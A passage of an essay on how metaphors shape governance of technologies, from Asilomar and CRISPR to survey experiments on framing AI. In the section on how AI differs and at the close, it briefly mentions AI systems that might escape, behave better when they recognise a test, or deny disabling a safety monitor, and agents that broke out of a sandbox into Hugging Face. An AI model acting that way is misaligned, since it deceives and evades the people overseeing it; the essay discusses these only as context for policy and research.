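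About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments under ordinary laboratory conditions, riskier ones would need sealed cabinets and controlled air flow, and the most dangerous would have to wait. They also planned a biological barrier, using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned these ideas into rules with four levels of physical containment.

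Frankenstein came up in a debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky genetic experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease or even a monster. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff made the argument more carefully, writing that people can stop splitting the atom, but "you cannot recall a new form of life". The city halted the work for some months and asked a panel of residents to hear both sides. The panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra safeguards, and the city passed an ordinance doing so in 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

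No epidemic followed, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The precautions may have worked, or the danger may have been small all along. The scientists' sense of responsibility also explains only part of their restraint. Lawyers at Asilomar told them they could be sued for accidents, many scientists feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they did not act, and the NIH could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda, which made agreement much easier.

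### "Editing" an embryo

The ethics of altering people became urgent after 2012, when researchers showed how to cut DNA at a chosen place with a tool called CRISPR. Scientists and journalists called this gene editing, a term borrowed from writing, where an editor corrects a mistake in a draft and can put the old sentence back if the new one is worse. The term conveys CRISPR's precision fairly well, since earlier methods often inserted genes more or less at random. It fits embryos badly, because the repair can go wrong even when the cut is in the right place, and a person born with the change can pass it on to their children.

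In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had altered to protect them from HIV. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The changes did not match the natural variant that gives some people resistance, and in one twin only one of the two copies had changed.

More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on making genetically altered children. That December, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, finding that his team had forged ethical approval documents. China later made such experiments a specific crime.

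The critics kept saying "editing", so the mild word evidently did not soften their criticism. There is also no good reason to think that it caused the experiment, which had more to do with one man's ambition and a lack of supervision. Perhaps the word matters more before anything has gone wrong, when people are deciding whether to pay attention.

The case also shows a limit of the Asilomar approach. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 had already called such births irresponsible, but that did not stop someone willing to ignore them.

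### Highways, frontiers and places

The names people gave the internet in the 1990s implied different laws. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on three of them. A "World Wide Web" sounds like something that grew by itself and nobody can regulate. An "Information Superhighway" is infrastructure, which suggests public money and federal rules. "Cyberspace" could be a new frontier, or another territory where states enforce property rights.

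The highway metaphor, which suggested a publicly funded network, was popular in Washington. But in 1995 the American government retired the publicly funded network that had carried much of the internet's traffic, and private companies took over. The metaphor made little difference because the companies were willing to pay for the cables and many politicians preferred to let them.

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, took the frontier metaphor literally. In February 1996 he published a declaration of independence for cyberspace, telling governments they had no sovereignty there. He was protesting a new American law that made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down the main parts of that law in 1997, but it did so by applying the American constitution to the internet, which Barlow had declared independent of governments.

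The court compared the web to a vast library and a sprawling shopping mall, and declined to treat it like radio and television, where broadcasters have weaker free-speech rights. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that the internet was like a place, but reasoned that because cities can keep adult shops in certain zones, a future law might do the same online once websites could check a visitor's age. In 2025 the court upheld a Texas law that requires such checks.

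Treating a computer as land can also mislead. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and Intel argued that he was trespassing on its computers. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim by four votes to three in 2003, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor stopped them working. The majority based its decision on the effect on the equipment rather than on whether Hamidi had entered somewhere.

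Maas gives other cases where the choice of comparison had consequences. American courts in the mid-2000s tended to treat search results like a newspaper's editorials, which makes it hard for a government to dictate what a search engine shows. The American military described cyberspace as a domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space, which supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command, though a serious intrusion into military networks in 2008 was another and probably better reason for it. People who call data "the new oil" suggest that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while those who call it labour suggest that companies owe something to the people who produce it.

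Courts may have to make a similar choice about chatbots. Section 230, an American law from 1996, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might share some of that protection if judges see the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but could be liable for false statements if they see it as the author of what it writes.

### Nanotechnology, asbestos and modified crops

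Maas notes that comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops strongly influenced early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across. Asbestos was a useful material that killed people decades after they inhaled it, whereas modified crops had met fierce public opposition in Europe although scientists had found little evidence that eating them was harmful.

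Scientists could test the asbestos comparison. Some carbon nanotubes are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation and lesions like those from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The analogy held for some nanotubes but not for nanotechnology in general, and it gave regulators a reason to look at the shape of the fibres.

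Governments held public discussions about nanotechnology early, partly because they feared another revolt like the one over genetically modified crops. No comparable revolt came. The discussions may have helped, but most people never paid nanotechnology much attention, and it reached them in products such as sunscreen rather than in food that environmental groups were already campaigning against.

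### Where AI is different

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb and public money paid for most of the biology discussed at Asilomar. Kennedy could order American tests to stop, and the NIH could cut off grants to a laboratory that broke its rules. No official has either power over a company that has billions of its own to spend. This weakens the comparison with Asilomar, because AI researchers who agree to stop may also be giving up their employer's income. Restraint is still possible. The Commerce Department used an ordinary export law to get two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, and early biotechnology companies largely followed the NIH rules although the law did not require them to.

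Copying is a bigger problem for the nuclear comparison. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and inspectors can count missiles as they are cut up, but nobody can count the copies of a model's weights. Arms reductions are therefore a better guide to limiting the training of new models than to recalling old ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge also applies better to new models, because people need tacit knowledge of design to train a better model but not to run a finished one. The need for tacit knowledge is becoming a weaker protection as companies hand more of the research to AI agents, because this puts some of the designers' skill into software that can also be copied.

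The fact that AI models are easy to copy does not weaken the comparison with genes, since bacteria copy themselves too. That was Chargaff's point, and it is why biologists put so much effort into containment before release. Biologists could use a strain that dies outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how to make a capable AI model that stops working when somebody steals it.

The most important difference is that an AI system can act and speak. It might try to escape, behave better when it recognises a test, or deny having disabled a safety monitor. A microbe may escape, but it cannot do the other two, and a warhead can do none of them. Containment levels and missile counts both depend on the thing being inspected having no influence over the inspection. The difference therefore weakens every comparison in which people relied on tests or monitoring to decide what was safe. It does not weaken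 comparisons about who is responsible, because people still choose what to build and where to run it.

The makers of a technology sometimes warn about it. Berg asked others to postpone the kind of experiment that he was planning himself. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, became a prominent critic of American nuclear policy. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) recalled an earlier impression that the bomb might end great wars altogether. The bomb's makers knew the physics better than anyone, but they had no special ability to predict what governments would do with the bomb.

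Makers now give the warning from a different position. Berg and his colleagues stopped work before they held their meeting. Oppenheimer had left the weapons laboratory by 1953, and the government took away his security clearance the next year. The heads of AI companies mostly warn the public while selling the technology and preparing to train the next model.

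## What experiments show about metaphors and opinion

Historical cases cannot show how much a metaphor by itself changes people's minds, but experiments come closer. Researchers write two or more descriptions of the same thing, randomly assign people to read one, and compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers have found a framing effect, a change in opinion caused by how something is described.

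It is difficult to change only the metaphor and keep the issue it describes the same. Some researchers change a single word, some a whole message and some a picture. The more they change, the less certain it is that the metaphor caused any difference in opinion.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, but the statistics were identical. Everyone then proposed a solution. In a version where the two reports differed by one word, 71% of the beast group suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 54% of the virus group. Most of the others suggested social reforms, such as better schools. When the researchers asked what had influenced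 them, people usually pointed to the crime figures, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

Gerard Steen and two colleagues looked for the effect again in 2014 and did not find it. In four experiments, they added a version of the report with no metaphor and removed other phrases that might have reinforced the beast or virus metaphor. In two of them, they also asked for people's views before they read anything. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement, whichever version they read. The original experiments could not have shown this because they included neither a version without a metaphor nor a measure of people's views before reading.

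Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two new experiments, in which the metaphors again made a difference. They argued that American opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and that researchers need to know how people currently see each policy before they can detect a metaphor's effect on support for it. This is reasonable, but an effect that depends on current opinion and on which policies are listed is a weak basis for advising a politician on which word to use. Opinion about AI has probably been less settled than opinion about crime, so a result from 2020 may not hold in 2026.

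The average effect of metaphors on opinion looks small. In 2002, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled experiments comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones, and found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and persuading the audience. This is roughly the difference between 46.5% and 53.5% support, which could decide a close referendum but wouldn't change most people's opinions.

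In a 2019 meta-analysis of political metaphors, Britta Brugman and colleagues separated metaphors that work through individual words from those that shape the reasoning of a whole message. The distinction matters for AI because most experiments on AI changed whole messages.

### A war or a race against climate change

*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) compared two metaphors that are also common in talk about AI. About 3,000 people read a brief article on American efforts to cut carbon emissions. The article described these efforts as a war against climate change, a race against it or, in the version without a metaphor, an issue. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own habits. Readers of the version without a metaphor tended to fall in between,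 so the race metaphor did not raise urgency and may have lowered it slightly.

The opponent in this experiment is a problem, not another country, so the results apply more to Tegmark's wisdom race than to the race between rivals. They give some reason to doubt that his metaphor will rouse people who are not already worried. The phrase "arms race" combines the metaphors of war and race, and the experiment cannot show which would have more effect.

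*War metaphors in public discourse* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2018), a review of the wider evidence, concludes that war metaphors attract attention and motivate action, but can do good or harm depending on the context, so blanket advice for or against them is misguided. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported in 2015 that describing cancer as an enemy made people less inclined to take precautions that involve holding back, such as drinking less alcohol. Much of what people propose for AI safety also involves holding back. A war metaphor might therefore make people more worried about AI without making them more willing to slow down, though this is only a guess based on research about cancer.

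### Pandora's box without the box

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested a "social progress" frame against a "Pandora's box" frame in a March 2020 survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither. The survey then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing, funding and banning it.

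Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the alarming one. The researchers put the difference at 0.17 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the hopeful statement would be more supportive about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the statements had no effect.

People who read neither statement averaged 2.50, and reading just one made no significant difference. But the experiment could have missed a small effect. The average for each statement differed from 2.50 by 0.09, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require more than 1,600 people in each group, and these groups had about 500. People who read both statements averaged 2.55, close to the group that read neither. This is consistent with opposing frames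 cancelling out, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

"Pandora's box" is the researchers' name for a type of argument. The alarming statement participants read was that AI could end humanity. It included no mention of Pandora or a box, and no claim that anything is impossible to take back. People who believe AI could end humanity have a good reason to support it less. The experiment therefore shows that frightening claims can slightly reduce support for AI, but not what the image of an opened box, or a genie out of its bottle, adds to them.

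The researchers also varied the pictures, showing participants an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, two friendly-looking robots, the villains of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves but did in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful statement came with the speaker and Siri logo, and lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming one came with the film villains.

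That gap of almost half a point is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each. If neither words nor pictures had any effect, chance would still produce a gap of about 0.3 between the extremes of 16 such groups, so the real effect is probably much smaller than half a point. The statistical test still suggests that some combinations mattered, and it makes sense that matching words and pictures would reinforce each other.

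### "Echo" and "amplify"

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on wording, has tested metaphors for AI that come from sound. Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" the biases of society. The advice is based on interviews, discussion groups and three online surveys of 7,867 American adults in total. The institute ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, at least three years before the report, and began them before ChatGPT was released.

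Each participant either read one short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. The researchers tried 32 messages. Some defined AI, and others appealed to fairness, rights or justice, complained of a rigged system, or described the people who work on AI at every stage. Besides the echo and the amplifier, the metaphors included data as something to be mined and AI as a process that shreds data and tapes the pieces back together. In earlier interviews, the institute had also compared AI to steroids, a telescope and a saw that follows a groove.

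The institute published these results for the messages it recommends:

| Message | Belief | Change compared with people who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | Down 4.0% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | Up 3.6%, marginally significant |
| AI echoes bias | Biased generative AI causes harm | Up 1.8%, not significant |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | Up 6.5% |
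| People work on AI at every stage (two versions) | AI does not need humans | Down 4.4% and 6.2%, one of them marginally significant |

These are percentage changes in a score out of 100. If people who read nothing scored 60, for example, a 6.5% rise would be about 4 points.

The echo metaphor had a significant effect only in the version that also told readers they live in an unbalanced society where the powerful have a lot of control. This is a substantial political claim, and it may have caused the effect by itself. Testing this would require another group that reads the same claim without the word "echo". The amplifier message has the same problem, because it also explains that AI cannot recognise biased data.

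The number of tests is another reason for caution. If 32 messages are each compared with a control group on five sets of questions, there are 160 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about eight of them would look significant even if no message had any effect. The institute describes no correction for this.

The surveys also asked about support for regulation, such as letting citizens sue AI companies or requiring audits of training data. The published results include no effect on those answers, or on whether people thought the government, companies or society could reduce bias. A campaigner who follows the advice may therefore help audiences understand bias better without increasing their support for regulation.

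The institute's wording can also leave people with a poor idea of what AI can do, as Sinha's "text-prediction engine" can. The institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it is not conscious. In discussion groups, this calmed people who feared that AI might take over. But AI can do harm without being conscious, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

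### What people call AI, and whether they trust it

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected metaphors from the public instead of supplying them. In most months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They got 11,790 usable answers and used software to help sort them into 20 groups.

The largest groups of metaphors compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%), and an assistant or a robot (8% each). Only 0.5% compared it to a thief. A group that includes genies, wizards and fortune-tellers made up 4%, but people in this group mostly talked about how magical AI's abilities seem, whereas the AI safety literature uses genies to talk about wishes that go wrong. Races and walled gardens are not among the 20 groups. This is little evidence of how familiar they are, because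 the researchers asked for a metaphor for how AI works, and a race describes how companies and countries behave.

Humanlike metaphors became 34% more common over the period. More people compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine.

People's metaphors were also linked to how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much someone used AI together explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and scores for how warm, competent and humanlike each metaphor sounded explained a further 6%. The researchers call these strong predictors, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

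Calling AI a friend might make people trust it. People who already trust it might also be more likely to call it a friend, or good experiences might lead them to do both. Suppose 500 people have found a chatbot helpful and 500 have not. In the first group, 80% trust AI and 30% call it a friend. In the second, 20% trust it and 5% call it a friend. Even if the word makes no difference to trust within either group, about 71% of the people who call AI a friend would trust it, compared with about 45% of those who don't.

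| | Call AI a friend | Use another metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| People who found it helpful | 150, of whom 120 trust it | 350, of whom 280 trust it |
| People who did not | 25, of whom 5 trust it | 475, of whom 95 trust it |
| Everyone | 175, of whom 71% trust it | 825, of whom 45% trust it |

A survey of all 1,000 people would find much more trust among those who call AI a friend, even though the word has no effect on trust. Cheng and colleagues adjusted for how often people used AI, but not for whether it had worked well for them. They also surveyed different people each month, so they could not check whether a person's metaphor changed before their trust did.

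Some of the link between warmth and trust may come from how warmth was measured. Software scored each answer for warmth, and the answers often included a reason for the comparison. One participant compared AI to a wise old friend because it knows a lot and gives very helpful advice. That answer already expressed trust, before the participant reached the questions about trust.

Cheng and colleagues accept that their data cannot show cause and effect, but they warn that designers' metaphors may affect users' behaviour. They also suggest that it may be more accurate to think of AI as a tool than as a genie or a god. This may be good advice, but it needs experimental support.

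### Machines, tools and companions

An experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, produced nearly the opposite pattern. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, each about five minutes long, or no video. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three shared the same narrator, graphics and introduction to how models learn.

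People who watched the tool video trusted the models' answers more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 on a seven-point scale), and the other two groups were in between. Designers who followed the advice to replace "friend" with "tool" might therefore increase trust. The comparison is rough, since watching a video about companionship is different from choosing the word "friend" oneself. But it shows why people shouldn't expect to change trust just by changing a metaphor that correlates with it in a survey.

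The companion video did change people's beliefs about language models. Participants used the same seven-point scale to rate how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from doing computations to having free will and feeling tired. The companion group gave higher ratings than everyone else for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and for a set of capacities, including having intentions, that the researchers labelled emotional (2.15 against 1.62). Every group rated bodily capacities such as tiredness near the bottom of the scale. The result held when the researchers left out the five capacities the companion video mentioned, so viewers had drawn some conclusions beyond what it said.

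The researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people in August 2025 and found the same effect on beliefs. This time, participants also answered difficult factual questions using answers from an invented AI system, some of which were wrong or contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as the system about 75% of the time, and which video they had seen made no significant difference.

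The machine video had one effect on behaviour. All groups relied less on answers that contradicted themselves, but viewers of that video relied on them least, agreeing 57% of the time against an average of 62%. Learning how a model generates text may have made them more alert. Little depended on the questions in the experiment, so a person deciding whether to follow a chatbot's medical advice might react differently.

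The second round shows that the video works on new people, but not how long its effect lasts. In the companion group, people who had just used the invented system's answers gave lower ratings for thinking than people who had not. Some of what people take from a metaphor may therefore fade once they use the product.

### What makes legislators pay attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on what engages legislators. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails gave expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the control emails described the think tank. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. This was true of both parties, according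 to the researchers' summary for LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

This is some of the best evidence that presentation can influence people with power over AI, because the offices were doing their normal work rather than answering a questionnaire. But a story differs from a page of facts in many ways besides its metaphors, and engaging with an email is a much smaller step than voting for a bill.

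Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined nearly five million tweets about AI by members of the public between 2017 and 2019, and 1,477 by members of Congress. About 13% of the Congress tweets treated AI as a contest between countries, compared with 4% of the public's. When the public talked more about AI in general, or about its economic side, Congress tended to follow. Public discussion of ethics had no such effect.

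These are correlations over time, so they cannot prove whether the public influenced Congress. But they make it doubtful that Congress would stop talking about a race just because the public dropped the metaphor. Much of the race rhetoric in Washington came from companies, commissions and officials, and survey experiments on ordinary Americans do not measure how the rhetoric affected those groups.

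### Who is responsible, and who is in control

Critics of humanlike language, such as Bender and Inie, worry that it hides the people behind AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that worry more directly than any of the experiments above. Between January and May 2026, the researchers gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to buy or watch. Each set came in two versions with the same content, one of them in more humanlike language. For example, where one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

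The plainer articles on recommendation systems also changed who was acting. In the humanlike version, the systems were "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the plain version, companies used the systems to influence them. This is close to what Brookings recommends to lawmakers.

Before and after reading, participants considered cases in which an AI system had caused harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. They also said whether they agreed with statements about people losing control of AI, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced systems.

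The wording made little difference. The researchers tested for an effect using Bayes factors. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. With both kinds of AI combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including all those on responsibility and loss of control. The result for the remaining measure was inconclusive.

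The evidence for language models alone is weaker, though. It favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility, but was inconclusive on the user's responsibility, the AI's own responsibility and loss of control. Most of the current argument about humanlike words is about language models, so the combined result offers only limited reassurance.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The change in confidence is harder to interpret because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after. Even these articles did not clearly change beliefs about losing control of AI, and the evidence suggested little or no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers. Such beliefs may be hard to change in one sitting, whatever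 the wording.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. The results on "Pandora's box" and the echo fit that conclusion, since both messages made claims that people could accept or reject. But the articles in the main comparison were calm explanations of how AI works, so the conclusion may not apply to a headline like "AI went rogue" after a break-in. A reader of that headline wants to know who did it and may have little else to go on.

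An earlier experiment suggests that wording can matter more in that situation. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 study in which Ziv Epstein and others varied whether an AI image generator was described as an agent or a tool, and whether the information about it was positive or negative. These changes affected how humanlike the generator seemed and how much credit people gave to the different parties behind a work of AI art. Credit for a picture differs from blame for an intrusion, but both require people to divide responsibility for a particular event.

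In December 2022, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,035 Americans saw either real tweets about image generators or no tweets. One tweet came from a company founder who called AI art real art, and another came from CNN, about artists who were furious that their work had been used to train an AI. The tweets influenced some opinions about the technology. Real tweets made the experiment more realistic, but they differed in author, pictures and argument as well as wording, so the effect cannot be attributed to any one metaphor.

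None of the researchers named here paired one of the seven images with a question about who is responsible for AI's harms or whether people can control it. Several came close:

| Image | Closest experiment | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Built or grown | Chen and colleagues' machine video | Beliefs about a model's mind, trust and reliance |
| Breaking or breaking out | Hou and colleagues' humanlike wording | Responsibility and loss of control, but with no story of an escape |
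| Rivals' race | Zhang and Dafoe's articles on an arms race | Support for military AI and for cooperation with China |
| Wisdom race | Flusberg and colleagues' race against climate change | Urgency, risk and willingness to act, but not about AI |
| Wish-granting genie | None; Cheng and colleagues counted genies in a survey | Trust and willingness to use AI |
| Genie out of the bottle | Bingaman and colleagues' "Pandora's box" statement | Support for developing, funding and banning AI |
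| Walled garden | None of these | Nothing |

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same account of the Hugging Face incident, including the warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen, and vary only whether the agents "escaped", "got out" or "broke out of their sandbox". They could then ask how much the company is to blame and whether anyone could have stopped the agents. If the effect were as small as the one in the "Pandora's box" experiment, about 550 people in each group would give them a good chance of finding it. They would also need to ask the same people again a few weeks later, because a difference that disappears by then is unlikely to affect a vote or a jury.
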